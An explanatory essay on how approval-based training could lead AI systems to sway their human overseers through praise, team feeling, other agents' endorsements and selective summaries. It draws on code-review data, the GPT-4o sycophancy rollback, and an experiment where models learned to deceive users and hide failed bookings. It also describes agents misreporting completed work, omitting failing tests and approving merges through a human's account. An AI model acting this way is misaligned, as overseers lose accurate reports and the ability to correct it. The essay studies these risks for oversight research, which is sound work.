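# Praise and belonging as AI influence over human overseers

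## How people oversee AI systems and how their approval trains them

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to check AI systems and keep them under control. An overseer is a person whose judgement affects what developers train an AI system to do, what the system may do, or whether it stays in use. Overseers test systems for dangerous behaviour and make oversight decisions, which include rating, correcting, approving or rejecting a system's work, restricting what it may do, and releasing or retiring it. Developers use many of these decisions in training, so overseers also help to shape a system's next version.

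A software engineer might start her morning with a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, that a coding agent opened overnight after finishing a task. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands with little supervision. The change touches forty files. The agent's tidy summary of what it did and why begins by thanking the engineer for her comments on last week's change, and two other agents have posted reviews recommending approval. She has six more pull requests to get through before lunch. She can read all forty files, or she can read the summary, look at the two or three files it marks as delicate, and approve the change.

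The scene is made up, but researchers have documented most of what is on her screen. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and found that each agent had its own style of description. They also counted polite phrases such as "thank" and "happy to". OpenAI's Codex wrote the most structured descriptions and had the highest merge rate, 83%, compared with 43% for GitHub Copilot. Politeness did not clearly make reviewers more favourable. Cursor's descriptions scored high on politeness and drew the largest share of negative comments, though reviewers still merged 65% of its work. These results don't show that style caused the outcomes, since easier changes may tend to have better-organised descriptions.

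Agents also review each other's work in practice, which can make it unclear who decided what. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined twelve weeks of records at a London fintech startup where Manji was technical lead. From 3 October, every change that people or their agents merged into the main code had an approval from an account other than the author's. Yet 71 of those 263 merges rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's own account. Manji had made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to the agents, but there was no record of which were which. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar findings from research on public code repositories, where many AI-written pull requests get no review, automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest, and people often steer the agent instead of checking the code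 independently.

### Who the overseers are

Paid raters do the smallest and most repetitive oversight work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists three jobs for workers it engages through outside platforms: preference selection (picking the better of two answers), safety evaluation (judging whether an answer is harmful) and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). A single choice between two answers has very little effect on its own, but training combines a great many of them.

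Users are overseers too, although few would describe themselves that way. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers, or come back the next day. Any such measure of satisfaction becomes an approval signal once a developer uses it to train a system or to choose between versions. No single user decides anything, but there are many of them. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in April 2025.

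Staff who use AI systems at work and answer for the results, like the engineer above, also oversee them. They decide what to hand over, which actions to permit, and whether to accept the finished product. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a privileged command, without a close look. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So care in one kind of decision doesn't reliably carry over to another. Volume is part of the problem, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% often met agents that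 reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, which is a reason to be wary of agents' summaries. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits.

Records of actual use show a similar unevenness. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, because most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default in place of most permission requests, and some of its customers' engineers now receive finished pull requests instead of frequent small questions. Reviewers therefore exercise more of their judgement at the end of the job, when they know least about how the work was done and depend most on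 the agent's account of it.

Safety evaluators check models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release and sometimes afterwards. They decide whether a model has passed a test, how serious an incident was, and what to tell whoever makes the final decision. Anthropic runs most of these evaluations itself, but the same system card describes outside evaluators whose findings inform the company's risk assessments and launch decisions.

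Managers make that final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards for the most capable models, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the result. Managers can read only a small fraction of a model's output, so they have to rely largely on test scores, usage figures and colleagues' impressions. Anything that influences the judgement of raters, users or evaluators can therefore indirectly affect the manager's decision.

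### How ratings become training

A language model first learns patterns from an immense amount of text. After this stage, it can continue a passage but is not yet a helpful assistant. Human approval enters in the next stage, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call post-training in the *International AI Safety Report*. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind it, describes the following sequence.

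1. **Examples.** People write good answers to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. **Preferences.** The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this many times over.
3. **Reward model.** A second model learns to predict the raters' choices. Given any answer, it returns a number, the reward, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.
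4. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The third step has a simple mathematical core. In the most common version, if answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

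P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A two-point lead raises the predicted chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to fit these predictions to the raters' recorded choices. The reward is therefore a forecast of approval. Accuracy raises it to the extent that raters notice and care about accuracy, and anything else that makes raters prefer an answer raises it too.

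Once trained, the reward model stands in for the raters and can score far more answers than people could read. This scale is the method's main appeal, but it also means that a small, consistent bias in the raters' choices can matter. If raters slightly prefer the friendlier of two equally good answers, the reward model can learn that preference and apply it to every answer it scores.

Developers also train on signals other than approval. For mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check whether the answer is right or the tests pass, and Bengio and colleagues treat learning from such verifiable rewards as a separate branch of reinforcement learning. These checks may do a lot to shape the code an agent writes, but it's harder to write one for the agent's summary of that code, or for the summary's tone. Developers also combine signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*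 (2025) lists the considerations behind the company's rewards: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each one shapes the resulting model.

### How approval picks the version that ships

Developers usually build several candidate versions of a model and choose among them, so people's approval can affect which version is chosen as well as how it is trained. OpenAI described four kinds of check before a release in 2025: automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety evaluations, and small A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares the results with those for the existing one. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

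These measures are vulnerable to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Users often like sycophantic answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated such answers as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the AI system that gave them.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*. They report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had by then become an important measure inside the company. One candidate for the update, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because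 users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Managers released it anyway on 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and within three days the company had begun to withdraw the update.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval therefore influenced both HH's training and the decision to release it. The expert testers had only an impression to set against the figures, and OpenAI's release checks included no test that could have measured sycophancy. The company later called the launch "the wrong call"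 and said it would block releases over behaviour of this kind even when the A/B results looked good.

Return visits often show that users find ChatGPT useful, which is the reason an OpenAI spokesperson gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries for tracking them. But a return visit looks the same in the data whether the person came back for a correct answer or for a compliment. OpenAI is also under strong commercial pressure to raise usage. The reporters write that in October 2025 an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

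### When the judge is also the audience

HH won over members of the public, though its flattery was crude enough that many of them objected within hours. Increasingly, the people who judge AI systems also talk to them all day. The engineer with seven pull requests may deal with the same agent every working day for months, and her judgement counts for more than a member of the public's. She reads the agent's summaries and thanks, and sees which other agents agree with it. Then she decides whether to accept its code and how much it may do next time without asking.

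AI systems that developers train or select for approval could come to win over their overseers by means other than good work, whether through praise, a sense of being on the same team, the agreement of others, or the choice of what to show them. Influence here means a change in an oversight decision that comes from something other than evidence about the system's work. Whenever an overseer becomes more lenient, the reason may instead be that the system has improved, and an outside observer may not be able to tell this apart from influence.

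There is little direct evidence about professional overseers. The closest evidence comes from code review, and it is suggestive at best. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests scored nearly twice as high as human ones on a measure of redundant code, yet reviewers expressed fewer negative emotions about them. The paper suggests that plausible-looking code may lead reviewers to lower their guard. That may be right, but the study measured the tone of comments, not the faults that reviewers missed, and people may just see little point in getting angry at a machine. The evidence about safety testers is anecdotal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in 2024, the testers said "thank you" to it more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" at the end of testing. Their story doesn't cover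 whether any testers went easier on it in their findings.

The large experiments on AI influence studied people who did not have the job of approving, restricting or retiring an AI system. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes studies with nearly 100,000 participants, who talked with AI systems or played games against them. About 77,000 took part in work on persuasion and 3,500 in a month-long trial of relationships with AI. Gausen also calls influence on humans an under-researched topic in AI safety.

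Much of the case therefore has to rest on evidence about ordinary users and human organisations, where supervisors, auditors and regulators have long had to judge people they also work beside. Neither closely matches the professional review of AI systems. A professional reviewer has checklists, colleagues and a reputation to protect, which ought to help and which a person chatting at home lacks. But the reviewer's contact with the system can last far longer than a month, and the system can send a friendly, well-organised note with every piece of work, which an auditor's client cannot do. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

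## What it means for an AI system to manage its overseer

An AI system manages its overseer when its messages, or its choice of what to show her, shift her oversight decisions in its favour for reasons other than the quality of its work. The engineer with seven pull requests encountered several forms of this in one morning.

Recognition is praise, thanks, awards, points or status that a person receives, such as thanks for last week's comments or a badge for finishing a hundred reviews. Belonging is a person's sense of being part of a "we" with a group or with an AI system. An agent that writes "we finally fixed the login bug" invites belonging, but the overseer may not feel it. Gausen calls a system's output relationship-seeking when it encourages people to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions.

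Social proof means treating the agreement of other people or agents as a reason to agree. The engineer relies on it if she approves a change partly because two agents already have. Information curation means choosing what an overseer sees and how to order and summarize it.

An AI system can influence its overseer through recognition, belonging, social proof and curation. These might produce loyalty, a disposition to favour the system's interests or continuation beyond what the evidence supports. An engineer who opposes retiring an agent because its replacement did worse in tests isn't loyal in this sense, but she is if she would still oppose retiring it after the replacement did better. Loyalty can lead to leniency, a lower willingness to flag faults that the overseer can still see. Tiredness can also lead to leniency, but probably towards every system, not just the one the reviewer is loyal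 to.

### Holding the evidence still

Gausen counts it as influence whenever an AI system convinces people to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise wouldn't have. That is too wide for oversight, because overseers ought to change their minds when they learn something new about the work. A narrower definition compares decisions made on the same evidence. Let e stand for the evidence in front of the overseer, such as the code and the test results. Let s stand for the social content around it, such as thanks or a friendly tone, and s₀ for neutral content. Then

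Influence = P(approve | e, s) − P(approve | e, s₀)

Each term is the chance that she approves, given whatever follows the bar. If reviewers approve a change 70% of the time when it comes with a plain note, and 76% of the time when the same facts come with warm thanks, the influence of the thanks is 6 percentage points. The influence would be negative if the thanks irritated reviewers and made them check the change more closely.

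Choosing the neutral version takes some judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same difficulty with recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see. To work out how much a recommender has changed someone, a researcher has to compare it with an alternative, such as random posts, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. For a reviewer, silence isn't obviously neutral, and a curt note might put her off, which would make a warm note look more powerful by comparison. A plain factual template is probably the best baseline.

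Other reviewers' agreement needs extra care because it is sometimes good evidence. If two colleagues have independently run the code and found that it works, the engineer should be readier to approve it. Agreement between two copies of one model that have read the same summary adds very little. The neutral version should keep what the other reviewers checked and found, and leave out only that they approved, so that any remaining difference in effect comes from the endorsement itself. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in AI conversations, includes a rule for a cruder version of this, "authority faking", in which the system uses outside endorsement to make its position harder to challenge instead of arguing for it.

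Loyalty raises a different problem because it builds up over time. Six months of friendly notes might make the engineer fond of an agent, so that she approves its work more readily whatever today's note contains. Comparing a warm note with a plain one today could then show no influence, because her fondness raises the approval rate for both. To detect the influence, s must include the whole history of contact, and the comparison must be with an overseer who reviewed the same work for six months without the friendly notes.

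### Why selected information needs another baseline

The formula doesn't work for information curation, because curation changes e itself. Suppose an agent runs a slow test, the test fails, and the agent leaves the failure out of its summary. The engineer might approve the change 90% of the time on the strength of that summary, whether its tone is warm or plain. The formula would then put the influence at zero. But with the full record in front of her, she might have approved only 40% of the time. That second decision is the right baseline:

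Curation effect = P(approve | selected record) − P(approve | full record)

The effect here is 50 points. In practice, the full record may be too long for anyone to read, which is why the engineer wanted a summary. A reviewer with far more time, or a summary by someone with no stake in the result, could substitute for the full record. Every summary leaves things out, and some omissions will change a decision by accident. Omissions that tend to favour approval across many summaries are more worrying.

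Choosing what people see can influence them without any false statements. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. The company wanted to know whether this would change the emotions people displayed in their own posts, and it did.

Experiments can easily miss this kind of effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with an AI model, while a control group read information cards. The model argued for one side, and the researchers also picked cards that favoured one side. This is a sensible way to isolate what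 conversation adds, but it can't show what the one-sided selection did, because both groups received it.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between manipulating a person and manipulating her situation. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), illustrates it with a case from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt and fools a police officer, who asks the ward to admit him. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him anyway. Curation involves some of both kinds of manipulation, since the agent arranges what the overseer sees and she ends up with a false picture. The psychiatrist's position is closer to some of the merges that Manji found, in which an agent satisfied the review rule by approving through a human's account, without changing any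 human's mind. Those merges aren't influence in the sense used here, and stricter control of accounts would deal with them.

### Sycophancy, persuasion, deception and courtesy

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts uncritical agreement with a user's feelings as sycophancy, as well as uncritical agreement on matters of fact. Sycophancy overlaps with recognition when the praise is undeserved. But an agent can reject an engineer's technical suggestion and still praise her thoroughness, and the praise may be accurate. The paper also describes AI sycophancy as mostly reactive and private, meaning that the system agrees after the user takes a position, and nobody else sees the exchange. Thanks in a pull request come unprompted and are visible to the whole team, so a test that checks only whether a model gives in to a user's opinion would miss them.

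Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as having transparent goals and relying on relevant facts and sound reasons that survive scrutiny. An overseer persuaded this way has new evidence or understands her existing evidence better. Deception means deliberately causing false beliefs. Accurate thanks don't cause false beliefs, but telling someone only selected truths can. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping somebody off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

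Ordinary courtesy is harder to separate from recognition, because the words are often the same. Eylon and Heyd, in *Flattery*, trace the word "flattery" to an act of smoothing down, an attempt to ease relations between people. Noggle points out that it would be odd to call dressing up for a job interview manipulation, although one day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is like the rest of the year. Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher whose work Noggle discusses, does count much everyday social smoothing as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad.

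An AI system's polite language matters for oversight when it changes the overseer's decisions. "Happy to help" is only courtesy if it doesn't affect those decisions. Counting polite phrases therefore doesn't measure influence. The DeepMind studies support this, since how often the model used manipulative cues didn't consistently predict whether it changed what people believed or did.

### What would make it manipulation

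Influence in this sense means an effect on decisions and doesn't imply blame, whereas manipulation usually does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disagreement among researchers about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. Carroll and colleagues sort possible definitions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows showing how the system's actions affect its reward. If a path from the actions to the reward passes through a person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to affect that state of mind. When the reward comes from ratings, one path passes through the rater's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without constraints, training on ratings probably gives a system an incentive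 to win approval by any available means, including manipulation. They add that a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little data or training to discover the behaviour.

Tests of harm that consider only the person being influenced are awkward to apply to overseers. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and Akbulut and colleagues likewise ask whether a change of mind damages the target's own interests. The engineer may enjoy the thanks, finish early and be no worse off, but if her leniency lets a fault through, it will harm the people who use the software. Any account of harm that fits oversight therefore has to include those who depend on the overseer's judgement.

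#### Intent

Carroll and colleagues treat a system as having intent if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about some objective. They say explicitly that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. Including intent in the definition of manipulation makes manipulation harder to measure, because researchers don't agree on how to detect intent. Leaving it out risks counting accidents, such as a manipulative message that a system tries once, at random, during training.

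Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. OpenAI used a partly human process of the same general kind when it selected HH, the version of GPT-4o that brought users back more often. Noggle lists several possible conclusions: manipulation needs no intent, such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or the blame belongs to designers who took too little care. The philosopher Marcia Baron has argued that even a person needs only an aim and some recklessness about how they reach it to count as manipulating someone.

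An AI system can influence oversight decisions without intending to. If warm notes make reviewers approve bad code, the code is just as bad whether the agent planned the effect or training happened to favour the habit. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. A developer can probably train away an accidental habit, but a system that plans for approval may find another way to get it. One possible test for intent, which Carroll and colleagues draw from earlier work on agents, is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

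#### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This separates it from persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open. Much AI research follows this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses a similar idea of covert optimisation, but doesn't require every feature it lists.

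Noggle objects to the hidden-influence view because people ordinarily call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, even though these are hard not to notice. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds the case of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also argues that the view makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. On that view, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride stops manipulating him once the buyer sees through the appeal, even if the salesman's behavior hasn't changed. Klenk adds that the view makes it tempting to respond to manipulation by educating its targets, when it is better to restrain the manipulators.

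Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from computers made people feel good and give higher evaluations even when they recognised that it was insincere or inaccurate. Defenders of the hidden-influence view would therefore seem too confident if they replied that Zaire's doubts are her own because someone who notices an influence can weigh it like any other consideration.

Klenk instead describes manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons to do so. Noggle holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or emotion, or a choice against one's own better judgement. Klenk's account fits approval training well, since a reward model trained on raters' tastes can give high scores to output that pleases them, whether or not that output shows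 them anything about the work. His account is also very broad, covering even parents who steer small children without explaining why. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

The engineer can see that the agent thanked her, but she probably can't see how much the thanks affected her, or whether training favoured thanking reviewers because earlier ones liked it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, but they admit that it is unclear which of these things would have to be hidden. Since that is unclear, and since an open attempt to please a reviewer can still distort a review, it makes sense to leave covertness out of the definition of influence and record it separately.

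### Four hard cases

**Deserved praise.** The engineer's comments last week improved the code, and the agent's thanks are accurate and proportionate, so they involve no sycophancy or deception. But last week's comments aren't evidence about today's change. If the thanks make her more likely to approve it, they have influenced her decision with something irrelevant to it.

Suppose an AI system praises reviewers only when they catch its mistakes. Holroyd (2024), in *Proleptic praise*, argues that praise affirms and entrenches values and puts pressure on its audience to affirm them too. This system's praise would promote careful checking, so reviewers would probably approve less faulty work. Under the formula, that is still influence, with a negative sign, though most people would welcome it. But praise for every spelling mistake might draw attention away from design flaws, and reviewers who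 enjoy the praise might grow attached to the system and resist replacing it. An overall approval rate would show neither problem, so it's better to record approvals of sound and faulty work separately, along with the kinds of fault that reviewers catch.

A warm system may win more approval partly because it does better work. Suppose reviewers approve 85% of the changes from a friendly agent and 60% of those from a colder one. If the friendly agent's changes still win approval 82% of the time when a plain note replaces the friendly one, warmth accounts for 3 points of the gap, and the other 22 probably reflect the work or the agent's reputation. The plain note should still identify the agent, because a good track record is legitimate evidence and reviewers may otherwise be using the friendly tone to work out who wrote the code. Warmth could also help the agent earn more approval, if reviewers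 give a pleasant agent fuller comments and it improves its work by learning from them.

An engineer flags an error in some code, and an AI agent replies that the code is correct and supplies a test. She runs the test, checks that it covers her concern, and withdraws the objection. This is rational persuasion, even if training has given the agent an incentive to win the exchange. The case changes if the agent knew of five other tests that failed. Each statement in its argument might still be true, but we should then compare her decision with the one she would have made had she seen all six results.

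### The argument in four premises

The argument that approval-trained systems could come to manage their overseers applies even if the systems don't want anything, but it requires all four of the premises below. If warmth sways ordinary users but not professional reviewers, for example, developers have a problem with their product but not with their oversight.

1. **Selection on approval favours whatever raises approval.** The flattery in GPT-4o is the best-known instance. Against this, approval is only one of several training signals and may carry too little weight to shape much else, especially if developers penalise flattery directly.

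2. **The levers raise approval or attachment.** They may do so weakly or not at all, since politeness brought coding agents no clear benefit in the pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, and the people in Gausen's month-long trial grew most attached to systems that were only moderately relationship-seeking.

3. **The effect reaches oversight decisions.** An overseer can enjoy a compliment and reject the code anyway. Human supervisors do sometimes soften towards the people they supervise, but an AI system can't take them to lunch or offer them their next job.

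4. **The usual checks miss it.** Satisfaction scores and approval rates look the same whether the system has improved or its overseers have softened. The obvious reply is that checks designed for the purpose could reveal it quite cheaply, for instance by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

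## Why training for approval or engagement could reward influence

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on reviewers' verdicts, with a reward of 1 when a reviewer approves a change and 0 when she rejects it. The agent can get more reward by writing better code, which is what the developer wants, or by making the reviewer more willing to approve the same code. Training strengthens both behaviors because an approval gets the same reward either way.

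Researchers call the second route feedback tampering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to formal work on reinforcement learning by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2021. On this view, a system trained to maximise any reward, not just ratings, can gain by influencing the source of that reward. A cleaning robot whose reward depends on a camera detecting no dirt could clean the floor or cover the lens. When the reward comes from a person, the equivalent of covering the lens is changing what she knows, believes or feels.

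Williams and colleagues also draw on a 2024 paper about changeable preferences by Micah Carroll and others. Carroll also led the 2023 work on defining manipulation. People's emotions, beliefs and preferences can change, and people see only part of what an AI system does. Changing preferences also make it hard to say what the system should aim for. A reviewer might dislike long, chatty summaries in January but enjoy them by April, after reading one every day. The summaries now suit her taste, but she got that taste from the system she is rating. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive to influence people, but Williams and colleagues, citing the same paper, think it unclear whether any would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

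### How a small advantage becomes a habit

Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model, because a model that chases a reward too hard can end up with strange replies that happen to score well. A common method is to charge a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

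The probabilities are those of each reply under the new and the starting model, and β (beta) sets the price of drift. At the best balance, reward minus β × log(new probability / old probability) is equal for every reply. If it weren't, the model could gain by making some replies more common and others rarer. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 1.

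Suppose the reward is the chance that a reviewer approves, and 10% of the starting model's replies contain praise. Suppose also that reviewers approve plain replies 70% of the time and otherwise identical replies with praise 74% of the time, so praise adds 0.04 to the reward. If β is 0.01, training multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.04 / 0.01), or about 54.6. The odds rise from 0.11 (10 to 90) to about 6.07, so 86% of replies now contain praise.

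This could happen even if very few reviewers cared about praise. Suppose 96 in 100 gave the same verdict with or without praise, and the other four switched from rejection to approval. Average approval would rise from 70.4% to 73.4%, which would look like a slight product improvement on a chart, although the work hadn't changed.

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of replies with praise after training |
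|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.04 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 86% |
| 0.005 | 99.7% |

These figures are invented, and a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. The formula also increases praise only if praise raises approval. If praise irritated reviewers and lowered approval by 4 points, the same training at a β of 0.01 would cut the share of responses containing praise from 10% to 0.2%. Praise could raise or lower approval among professional reviewers.

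Good code should earn far more approval than a compliment, so training favours good code when the model can produce it. But training can only strengthen replies that the model produces while practising. A model that already praises people in one reply out of ten supplies plenty of examples of praise, but if it almost never finds a certain kind of bug, there may be no success to strengthen. Praise therefore probably has its biggest advantage on tasks that the model can't yet do well, which are also the ones where careful review matters most.

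### Engagement and delayed results

A rating records how a reply struck someone at the time. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on ratings works well when people can judge success immediately, such as whether an answer followed instructions or produced working code. It works badly for personal advice, where the benefit or harm may take months to appear. Feedback on these delayed results is sparse and noisy, and training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. A developer can collect a rating after every reply but may never learn whether the user regretted taking the advice.

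Their paper is about personal advice, not professional oversight, but code review has some of the same problem. Tests can show within minutes that a change works, but it might take a year to discover that nobody can maintain it. By then the approval has already counted as a success. A developer could add a later reward for changes that last without repairs, much as Anderson and colleagues want to reward reduced regret and sustained progress towards a user's goals. However, it would be hard to work out which of several hundred earlier changes deserved the credit or the blame.

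Engagement measures cover longer periods, but Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better for the user. Contract renewals can also reward attachment. If a company renews its contract for a coding agent partly because its engineers would miss it, that renewal is an oversight decision, and it is also an approval signal if the developer uses renewals to choose between versions.

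Single ratings and continued use could therefore favour different kinds of influence. Ratings are better suited to rewarding a compliment that works straight away. A habit that builds loyalty over six months would be hard to learn from separate ratings, but a developer who compared several versions by their subscription renewals might choose the version with that habit without knowing why it did better.

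### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would produce these strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the latest version of the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations that another AI model had written, and lasted only one or two exchanges.

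There were four settings, which the researchers chose because they expected trouble in them.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage the desire, sometimes with practical advice |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
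| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made it |
| Help with bookings | No mention of an error | To conceal failed bookings or steer users away from booking |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, and training could find new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single ratings instead of comparisons between two answers. Preliminary runs with a different method gave similar results, and so did training Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama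 model. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

Some of the four settings support the argument better than others. In the therapy and political conversations, the model learned to tell people what they wanted to hear, which is sycophancy and needn't change anyone's mind. The advice setting is the clearest case of raising a score by changing the person. The model talked undecided users into something harmful, and their enjoyment of it raised their later ratings. But Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, because it assumes that the harmful choice goes well for the user. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training teaches a model to do whatever people approve of than that it teaches a model to change them.

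#### Picking out the susceptible few

At first, the model could exploit every simulated user's ratings. This was especially implausible for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. The researchers therefore made most users in that setting sensible and left a small minority who would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Short background descriptions suggested that the minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that everyone else could make their own decisions.

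Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and to give appropriate advice to everyone else. It learned to separate the two groups without being instructed to, because treating them differently earned the highest total reward. The pattern persisted when the descriptions no longer labelled the susceptible users as gullible.

This matters for oversight because reviewers differ too. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will compare its answers, so it can only learn tactics that work on the average rater. Williams and colleagues give this as a reason to think paid ratings are harder to exploit than users' ratings, except when raters talk to the model themselves. An engineer who reviews the same agent's work every day is more like a user, because the agent may have access to her name, her past comments and what she approved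 last time. If training rewarded the agent for tailoring its notes to each reviewer, it might thank those who respond to thanks and send the others a plain list of changes. An average over the whole team could then show hardly any effect.

Nobody in the experiment played a professional reviewer, so applying its findings to reviewers is an extrapolation. But harmful habits consistently carried over to related situations within a setting, and often to other settings, so a habit learned from ordinary users might also appear in messages to reviewers whose verdicts were never used in training.

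#### Remedies that sometimes backfired

Mixing examples of safe behaviour into each round did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which made a harmful model look safer.

Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. Training on exploitable ratings often had no effect on the model's scores for sycophancy or toxic language. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the trained model scored the same as the original. A general test contains few of the cues that set off the behaviour, so a model that misbehaves with one user in fifty can easily pass.

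Filtering the training conversations worked better. A second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed the harmful ones so that they wouldn't be used as examples of good behaviour. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter, including one with a list of written principles and one that punished the rejected behaviour instead of discarding it. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned to give harmful replies after training only on borderline conversations that the filter let through.

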